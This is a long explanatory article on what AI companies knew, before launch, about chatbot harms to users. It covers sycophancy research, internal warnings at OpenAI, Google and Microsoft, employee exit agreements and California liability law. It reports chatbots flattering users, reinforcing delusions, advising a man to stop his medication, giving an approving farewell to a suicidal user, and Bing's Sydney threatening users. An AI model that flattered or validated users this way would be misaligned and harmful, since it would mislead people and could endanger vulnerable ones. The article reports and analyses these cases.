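# Knowledge of risk inside AI companies: internal warnings, employee disclosures and what firms knew before launch

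## What it means for a company to know about a risk

An internal warning is a concern about a product's risk that staff, testers or appointed advisers raise inside the company that makes it. At AI chatbot companies, some warnings have been about psychological harm from chatbots that flatter users, go along with their delusions or replace human company. Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A smaller part concerns Meta, Google, Microsoft and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters users can befriend.

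Families of users who died have sued OpenAI, claiming among other things that the company knew of the danger. "Knew" is ambiguous here because, in a company with thousands of employees, the person who notices a problem is seldom the one who approves the launch.

### From training to launch

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict text. Further training shapes how it answers people. OpenAI described this further training, and the checks that follow it, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering.

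Staff first train the model on ideal answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to prompts, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers call these scores reward signals. One signal might track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight staff give each signal shapes the model's final behaviour. An update usually combines many small changes that teams have tested separately, so a problem may not appear until the changes are combined.

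The finished candidate then goes through several checks.

| Stage | What happens | Who is in a position to object |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Staff choose and weight the reward signals | Researchers who build and combine the signals |
| Offline evaluation | Software scores the model on fixed sets of test prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Staff who write the tests and read the scores |
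| Spot check ("vibe check") | Experienced model designers talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves | The designers themselves |
| Safety evaluation | Staff test whether the model would help a malicious user and how it answers questions about suicide or health; for the most capable models, "red teams" try to provoke dangerous behaviour | Safety staff and outside testers |
| A/B test | A small number of users get the new version, and the company compares ratings, preferences and usage | Analysts who read the figures, and users through their ratings |

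An objection carried more weight at some stages than at others. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI aimed them mostly at direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to stop a release. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), an academic commentary on the episode, pointed out that no personality test could block a launch in spring 2025. A model designer who disliked the tone of a new version could say so, and a manager could weigh that opinion against a favourable A/B test. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

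### Sycophancy and the harms linked to it

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, so a reply is not sycophantic merely because it is kind. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if three conditions are met: the user reveals a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply moves towards it; and independent judgement suffers as a result. By this test, comforting someone whose business has failed is not sycophantic, but telling them that their next scheme is brilliant because they plainly hope it is would be, even if the reply contains no false statement of fact.

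Sycophancy is harder to measure than to define. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have counted agreement with factual errors, support for the user's side in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user frames a problem. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) objects that researchers drew up an influential list of such features from theory, without checking whether ordinary people see them as distinct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The same paper warns that a personal question has no correct answer to check against, so neither users nor developers can easily spot sycophancy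 in a single reply. A/B tests offer little protection, because people often like being agreed with and a thumbs-up records what they like.

Three kinds of psychological harm come up repeatedly. The first is a chatbot reinforcing a delusion. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, describes a man who came to suspect he was living in a false reality. ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, and said he could fly from a 19-storey building if he believed hard enough.

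Emotional dependence is a slower kind of harm. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI describes it as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Ordinary affection for a chatbot used as a friend or partner does not by itself meet that description.

The most serious harm is encouragement of self-harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), which reviews the lawsuits, reports that on the morning of his death Zane Shamblin indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and that the chatbot replied with an approving farewell. OpenAI has acknowledged that signs of such danger can be subtle and spread across an otherwise ordinary conversation, which makes them easy to miss in tests that use single prompts.

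These conversations are a small share of use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to the chatbot. At the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring, those rates would mean roughly 350,000 people in the first group and 750,000 in each of the others. The estimates include signs of distress from any cause, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

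### Seeing a risk, reporting it and acting on it

People who accuse a company of having "known" about a risk tend not to distinguish between three questions: whether anyone inside the company saw the risk, whether the people who approve launches heard about it, and whether the company could have done something. The answers can differ for the same launch.

A company can know about a risk to different degrees. A tester may notice that a model's tone is odd without predicting that it will feed a user's psychosis. In July 2025 Georgetown Law listed unanswered questions about the April update, including what OpenAI's internal research and messages had shown about sycophancy beforehand and who had authorised the release. In its public account, OpenAI had said that discussions of the risk had gone on "for a while", but not who took part or how alarmed they were.

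A concern also has to reach senior people, but it can stall in a message thread or be softened in a summary for managers. Senior people can also receive wrong information. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Harrison Dupré (2026) reported the testimony in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. It came from a suit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company.

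A company with doubts can delay, run another test, change a reward signal, warn users or release to fewer of them. It can also fail to test for the problem. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, an essay by a writer whose team had built tests for AI misbehaviour, argues that OpenAI missed the sycophancy because it had not run the right tests. Such tests existed, and Georgetown Law points to public sets of sycophancy prompts, including one from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The essay also questions what a test would have shown, which is a fair doubt because even careful testing may give an unclear answer. When OpenAI later had clinicians grade replies to users in distress, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

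### Actual and constructive knowledge

Courts distinguish actual knowledge, which is direct and clear awareness of a fact, from constructive knowledge, which *Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law* (1996) defines as what a person "using ordinary care or diligence would possess". The concept of constructive knowledge keeps a company from benefiting from its own failure to look into a risk. California's rules matter most here because OpenAI, Meta and Google all have their headquarters in the state.

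Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) is the state's standard jury instruction for claims that a manufacturer negligently failed to warn. It requires the plaintiff to prove that the company "knew or reasonably should have known" of the danger, that a reasonable manufacturer would have given a warning, and that the lack of one was a substantial factor in the harm.

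Strict liability for failure to warn does not depend on whether a manufacturer acted reasonably, but it still requires knowledge. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn only of risks that were known or knowable at the time. A manufacturer whose own tests came out clean, against the findings of other scientists, might escape a negligence claim, but not a strict liability claim, which depends on what the scientific community knew. The corresponding jury instruction, *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), refers to knowledge "generally accepted in the scientific community". Published research could therefore count against a chatbot company whose A/B tests looked good. Anthropic reported in 2023 that the models that stand in for human raters during training often score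 a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. However, that finding concerned factual misconceptions and does not establish a generally accepted risk of psychological injury.

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a "product", which some courts have yet to decide. A federal court in Florida let design-defect and failure-to-warn claims against Character.AI proceed without deciding that question, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

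For ordinary liability, the rule on whose knowledge counts as the company's favors plaintiffs. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats a principal, such as a company, as having notice of whatever its agent knows and should, with ordinary care, pass on. An opinion published by Justia cites a 1952 decision that applied the rule even where the agent had told nobody. A company may therefore be treated as knowing about a problem that a tester found and was supposed to report, even if no executive ever heard about it.

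Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, require much more. Section 3294 of the Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and in a corporation the fault must lie with an officer, director or managing agent. Malice includes "despicable" conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, even without a wish to injure. *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (2023) explains that the defendant must have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. A managing agent is someone whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy, which would exclude most testers. So whether a warning reached senior management may matter a great deal for punitive damages, even if it makes little difference to compensation.

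A social media trial gives an idea of how this works before a jury. In March 2026 jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used their services compulsively since childhood, and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers had shown internal Meta documents, one of which read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that young users' safety had always been a priority, and both companies argued that science had not shown social media to cause mental illness. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*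 (2026). Both companies have appealed, as 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

A company's admission against its own interest deserves the most weight. OpenAI, for example, had little to gain by writing that it launched the April update without a specific test for sycophancy. But a company still chooses what to admit and how to phrase it.

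Authentic documents come next: emails, memos, test results and chat logs whose origin is not in dispute. They are especially valuable because people wrote them before the outcome was known, but a jury or a newspaper reader may see only one selected line of a long memo.

Accounts from named staff rank below these. Murati's testimony is stronger than an interview because she risked prosecution for perjury and lawyers could question her, though memory and old quarrels can still affect it. Accounts from anonymous staff quoted in the press rank lower still. These staff may be telling the truth at real risk to themselves, and a careful reporter will have checked who they are, but readers cannot judge what they were in a position to see.

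Allegations in lawsuits come last, because lawyers write complaints to win, often before they have seen any internal files. Many such claims rest on "information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but cannot yet prove them from direct evidence. In the Shamblin complaint, for example, the family alleges that OpenAI had "actual and constructive knowledge" that ChatGPT's humanlike design encouraged people to substitute it for human support, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The messages that Shamblin received, if authentic, count as documents even when they appear in a complaint. Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant files and answer questions under oath, can produce much firmer evidence for an allegation or leave it unsupported.

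### The problem of hindsight

Someone who already knows the outcome can misread even a genuine document. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, observes that once plaintiffs frame an AI case around what the company could have prevented, jurors "substitute hindsight for engineering judgement".

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a company prepares 1,000 updates, of which 50 (5%) would harm users. Its testers flag 80% of the harmful updates and 20% of the harmless ones. They therefore flag 40 harmful updates and 190 harmless ones, 230 in all, and the chance that a flagged update is harmful is

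(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%.

Most of the warnings are false alarms, even though the testers are fairly good, because harmful updates are rare. OpenAI makes the same point about software that looks for users in crisis. It compares the software to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

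Now suppose the company launches every update and a lawyer investigates the 50 that did harm. The lawyer finds warnings on file for 40 of them. The testers' warnings look much more reliable than they were, because nobody goes back to the 190 harmless updates they also flagged.

One ignored warning, then, does not prove recklessness. A 17% chance of harm is hard to describe as "probable," the word used for consequences in the instruction on punitive damages, but it is high enough that a reasonable company would look again before launching. The flag quadruples the odds that the update is harmful, from 1:19 to 4:19, whereas an update that nobody flagged has only about a 1.3% chance (10 in 770) of being harmful. If a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, also flagged the update, the chance of harm would rise to about 46%. Two testers who have already compared notes are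 not independent. The chance of harm also depends on how often updates are harmful overall. If one in five were, a single flag would mean an even chance of harm, so a company with a run of bad launches has less excuse for treating the next warning as a false alarm.

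## 2020–2023: Warnings before ChatGPT and in its first year

### The dispute over Replika

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotionally vulnerable users two years before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company let outside developers build products on its language model. One was Replika, an app in which people create an AI friend. Many users fell in love with their Replikas, according to Artem Rodichev, then the app's head of AI, and sexual exchanges were common. The fullest account of what followed is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

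Use of Replika grew rapidly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined the app more closely. When the app began charging for erotic messages, users protested on social media forums. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled distraught people writing that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

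Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, was alarmed that people in this state were trusting a model that nobody had trained to provide therapy. She tested how it handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. The published account includes no number of prompts or failure rate, so her tests show that the model could do this but not how often.

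Employees then debated AI companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some colleagues thought it risky to let Replika use OpenAI's technology. Others answered that adults should be free to do as they wanted. That argument had some force, because forum posts that suggested dependence to one reader could suggest relief from depression to another, and taking the companions away would hurt the people who wrote the posts. The argument is weakest for the cases Krueger tested, because a person in crisis who receives detailed guidance on self-harm has not made a considered choice to accept that risk.

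Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid developers from using its tools for "adult content", a ban it later decided to lift for adult users. The ban did not address eating disorders or suicide, which Krueger had tested questions about, or emotional manipulation, which her colleagues had been debating. It also did not stop developers from building companions that lonely people could come to depend on.

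In 2025, Krueger said that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In legal terms, "foreseeable" corresponds to constructive knowledge and "foreseen" to actual knowledge. As a named former employee who ran the tests herself, she is a good witness to one hazard, that a vulnerable person might ask about self-harm and get help with it. Her tests are weaker evidence about the later harms, because they concerned an earlier model and the account of the Replika debate does not mention delusions. It is also unclear how far up the company the memos went, though the change of policy suggests that at least part of the concern reached people with authority.

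### What researchers knew about sycophancy

Krueger worried about what a model might say to someone in distress, while other researchers asked whether the usual way of training models would teach them to please people. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) explained the problem with a story about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or "schemers" with plans of their own. The child can judge applicants only by how they behave in the interview, where sycophants do well.

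People who rate a model's answers are in the child's position. They will sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good, and training will then reinforce it. Cotra was writing about powerful future systems, and her examples were a financial adviser that puts clients into Ponzi schemes and a journalist that invents stories. She also reported the optimists' view that training could well produce an honest model. The mechanism she described requires only a fallible rater, though the essay did not predict that a chatbot would flatter someone into a delusion.

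In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the idea. In their test, a simulated user gives a short biography that reveals their views, then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language software. These questions have no agreed answer, so a model that ignored the biography would match the user's view about as often as it would by chance. The team found that larger models matched the user's view more often, up to the largest tested, which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Reinforcement learning from human ratings did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it.

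That summary comes from *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* by Wei, Huang and colleagues, who repeated the test at Google DeepMind in August 2023. In Google's PaLM models, sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter version to the 62-billion version, and by a further 10.0% in the 540-billion version. Training the smallest model to follow instructions raised its sycophancy by 26.0% on average. The team then tested the models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected the sums almost every time, but they tended to accept them when the user claimed to agree with them.

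Wei and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to give the models extra training on artificial examples in which the truth of a claim had nothing to do with the user's opinion. This training took between 20 minutes and six hours, depending on the size of the model, and made models repeat the user's opinion up to 10.0% less often. The researchers noted in a footnote that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments.

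But about two months later, in October 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported sycophancy in all five assistants they tested: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. Most of the researchers on the study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, were Anthropic staff.

| What the user did | What the assistants did |
|---|---|
| Asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and said they liked or disliked it | Gave warmer comments on work the user liked and harsher ones on work the user disliked |
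| Replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Often dropped correct answers; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure | Became less accurate, by up to 27% for Llama 2; GPT-4 held up best |
| Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked |

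To find out why, the team looked at 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's own training data, in each of which a person had picked the better one. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature counted:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

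Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are level. Each α is the weight raters give that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it. No single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

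Preference models, which replace human raters during training, learn from choices like these. Sharma and colleagues tested the one used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It rated a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The team made the test deliberately severe by picking each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage.

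Later research on that last observation has weakened the explanation that sycophancy comes from human ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models already deferred to claims in a prompt before any training as assistants, but only began to abandon their own answers under objection after that training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces most sycophancy in three families of open models to training stages before human preferences are used, and concludes that developers' choice of training data may matter more than raters' tastes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds that people prefer validating replies only slightly on average, and often when agreement is appropriate. If this also holds for commercial chatbots, it is harder for a company to blame sycophancy on what its users like.

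None of that was available in 2023. By October of that year, laboratories had evidence of sycophancy in leading commercial assistants, a plausible cause, and test questions that Sharma and colleagues had released for anyone to use. The questions covered facts, opinions and the quality of poems, but none measured how an assistant's agreement affected the user.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

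Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI did but did not release it to the public. Daniel De Freitas and other researchers built Meena, which Google described in a 2020 paper and later renamed LaMDA. The team wanted at least a limited release. Leadership refused, saying the chatbot did not meet company principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager quoted in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google's spokesman said that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day. Current and former employees said executives also feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising. De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer left in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI.

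Google also considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer there who had come to believe that the program was sentient. Lemoine said the company dropped the plan when his belief began to cause controversy internally. Google fired him, and has said that his concerns lacked merit and that he broke its rules by publishing his conversations with the program.

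In December 2022, according to Firstpost, Google's AI safety experts warned that people who took life advice from AI could suffer "diminished health and well-being" and a "loss of agency", and that some who grew too dependent might think the technology was sentient. Of the known warnings from inside the large companies in this period, this one is the closest to the harms later raised in court.

By then ChatGPT had been out for some weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm, while Meta staff circulated memos asking for faster approvals. Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation group, told the group that month that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still have to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for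 reducing bias. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, took these details from internal documents and 18 current and former workers.

One employee who tried Bard, the chatbot Google was preparing, called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February 2023, an employee posted a message begging the company not to launch Bard, which drew nearly 7,000 views.

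In March two reviewers from Gennai's group recommended blocking Bard's release. Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to people familiar with the process cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report republished by Communications Today. Gennai disputes this. She said that reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In both accounts senior people knew that reviewers had found risks, but it is disputed whether they learned that two of the reviewers wanted to block the release.

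Bard's critics worried mainly about false and dangerous statements. Gennai's group had also recorded that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, but this concern does not appear in either investigation as a factor in the reviewers' recommendation.

Google acted on some of the warnings. When Bard launched that month, the company said it had barred the chatbot from giving medical, financial or legal advice, and Bard pointed users in distress to mental health resources. *Google tests an AI assistant that offers life advice* (Grant, 2023) revealed that by August, Google DeepMind was testing AI on at least 21 kinds of personal and professional task, eight months after Google's safety experts had warned about life advice. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that "isolated samples of evaluation data" did not represent the company's product plans (Confino, 2023, *Google's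 A.I. is about to breach a new frontier*). The reply is reasonable to an extent, because a company that has heard such a warning ought to test before it decides.

Google was also developing a chatbot for Generation Z but shelved it in 2023. Senator Michael Bennet had already warned its chief executive and other technology leaders in a letter that children and adolescents were "especially vulnerable" to manipulation by chatbots. Fortune (2023) could not establish whether concern for children influenced Google's decision.

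### Microsoft and the Bing chatbot

Microsoft put a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot threatened users and told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behavior "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, another executive, made the same point to NPR (2023) and said the company did not regret the release.

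Microsoft had been testing an earlier version, code-named Sydney, with users in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude. It had told Gupta that reporting it would be useless because nobody would listen, and added "You are alone and powerless". Mollman (2023), in *You are irrelevant and doomed*, could not confirm that the messages were genuine but noted that they resembled what Roose and others later saw. The programmer Simon Willison also noticed the resemblance, and *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy of the thread, which is no longer on Microsoft's site.

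Scott was right only in that it took a member of the public to find the problem, and the complaint reached Microsoft's own website more than two months before the launch. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to the thread, wrote that the Microsoft representative who answered had "no idea what's going on", which suggests that the warning got no further than the help desk. The Irish Times' *Microsoft was tuning AI for months to fix disturbing responses* (2023), a Bloomberg report, suggests in its headline that the company was already working on such responses. Microsoft's own statement to Bloomberg was vaguer and said only that insights from the Sydney tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing. If so, the company had learned something from those users before the launch, which makes its surprise in February harder to believe.

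OpenAI warned its partner Microsoft to slow down because putting an inadequately trained model into Bing could produce strange replies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. Microsoft said it "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation". Neither company has published the warning, so the claim rests on press reporting.

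The previous spring, Microsoft's own ethicists had written in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and degrade critical thinking, according to Communications Today. After the launch, the company's Ethics and Society team, by then reduced to a few people, warned in writing that users could become too dependent on the tool and might mistake it for a human because it said "I" and used emojis. These concerns were closer to the subject of later lawsuits. Microsoft laid off the team in mid-March. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing. That same month another executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems the company could fix later.

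Microsoft responded by limiting how many messages a user could exchange with the chatbot. Jordi Ribas, who ran its search division, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and lead to "a tone that we did not intend". His explanation made it public in February 2023 that a model built on OpenAI's technology behaved worse as a conversation went on. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Bing's fault was different, since it grew hostile or amorous, but a developer who knew about it had good reason to test long conversations for other faults. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Bing episode started a discussion inside OpenAI about how badly behaved models might manipulate people.

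### A psychiatrist's warning

None of these known internal warnings mentioned psychosis, but a psychiatrist outside the companies raised the risk in August 2023. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, of Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* titled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* He argued that a chatbot feels so much like a person that users must hold the conflicting ideas that someone seems to be there and that nobody is. He thought this conflict might feed delusions in people already prone to psychosis, and that the mystery of how chatbots work left plenty of room for paranoid explanations.

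Østergaard illustrated the idea with delusions that a clinician would recognise. One imagined patient believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. Another stays up all night with it and emerges with a plan to save the planet. The second example is much like the cases that reporters described two years later, but in 2023 he had no real patients to report and did not estimate how many there might be.

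An editorial like this falls well short of the "generally accepted" scientific knowledge in California's jury instruction on strict liability, and its publication does not prove that anyone at OpenAI read it. It bears more on negligence, because a company with billions of dollars in funding and a product used by the general public could have asked a psychiatrist what might go wrong. Østergaard also attributed the danger to how human the chatbot seemed, not to its tendency to agree with users. Sharma and colleagues documented that tendency two months later, but they tested it on trivia and poems. Neither tested whether a model that gives in to a user about arithmetic would also give in to someone who insists that spies are watching them.

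### What the companies had yet to measure

By the end of 2023, people inside these companies had foreseen dependence, and OpenAI had seen its model give dangerous answers about suicide, but they did not know the scale of the problem. OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until 2024, and one of the researchers who did described it as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". Even in early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. The company therefore could not have known whether a frightening conversation was one in a thousand or one in ten million, or whether the people who had them were already ill. This is a real defence against the charge that OpenAI knew how much harm it was doing, but a weaker one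 against the charge that it should have found out, given what Krueger's tests had already shown.

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among researchers, who asked why it would matter whether people used it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, says the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Those figures do not show whether people return because the chatbot is useful or because they can no longer manage without it.

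## 2024: Secrecy agreements, the Right to Warn letter and the launch of GPT-4o

Former employees can be among the best witnesses to what a company knew, since they saw its internal debates and no longer need its approval. Until May 2024, however, OpenAI's exit paperwork gave its former employees a strong financial reason never to criticise the company, so their silence before then is poor evidence that they had no concerns.

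### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's value that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, over time. People in Silicon Valley tend to think of vested equity as wages already paid. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed that people who left OpenAI could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement or later broke it. On 22 May, Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, that showed how the arrangement worked.

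Under the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, departing employees had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose their vested equity. A general release is usually a promise not to sue, so a new recruit who noticed the clause had little reason to worry about it.

The release that OpenAI gave departing employees barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. In return, they received only the equity they had already earned.

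Employees also had to decide quickly whether to sign, and most did. In two cases that Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI pushed back when employees asked for another week or two to find a lawyer. One employee received an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

OpenAI made a different threat to one man who had refused to sign and sought legal advice. In new documents, the company said it would exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are occasional sales organised by the company, and staff depend on them because OpenAI is private and its equity cannot be sold on a stock exchange. He would have kept his equity but might never have been able to sell it.

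OpenAI told Piper that it had "never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity". That may well be true, but a company seldom needs to cancel equity if the threat is enough to make employees comply. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Because of the secrecy clause, readers of a polite resignation message could not tell whether the departing employee was content or had agreed not to criticize the company.

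### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, where his work included forecasting AI progress. He came to believe there was a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence, a program able to do anything a human can, would arrive by 2027. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he told Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

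He also refused to sign the exit papers and was prepared to lose all his vested equity. He estimated it was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, while TIME put it at about $2 million. He may not have had to give it up, because OpenAI promised a month later to let people keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed.

His refusal left him free to call OpenAI reckless, but confidentiality agreements still bound him and made it hard to publish proof.

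His most specific public claim was second-hand. He said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did so without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. After reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, the board, by his account, did nothing to stop the wider launch.

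Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, at first said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. After the New York Times published its report, Microsoft reversed its denial and confirmed that Bing had run small tests in India that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo was right about the missed review, though he knew of it only from others. Microsoft's admission does not settle his further charge that the board did nothing once it learned of the tests.

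### OpenAI's retreat

Altman responded publicly on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that the company should never have had a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to employees that later leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

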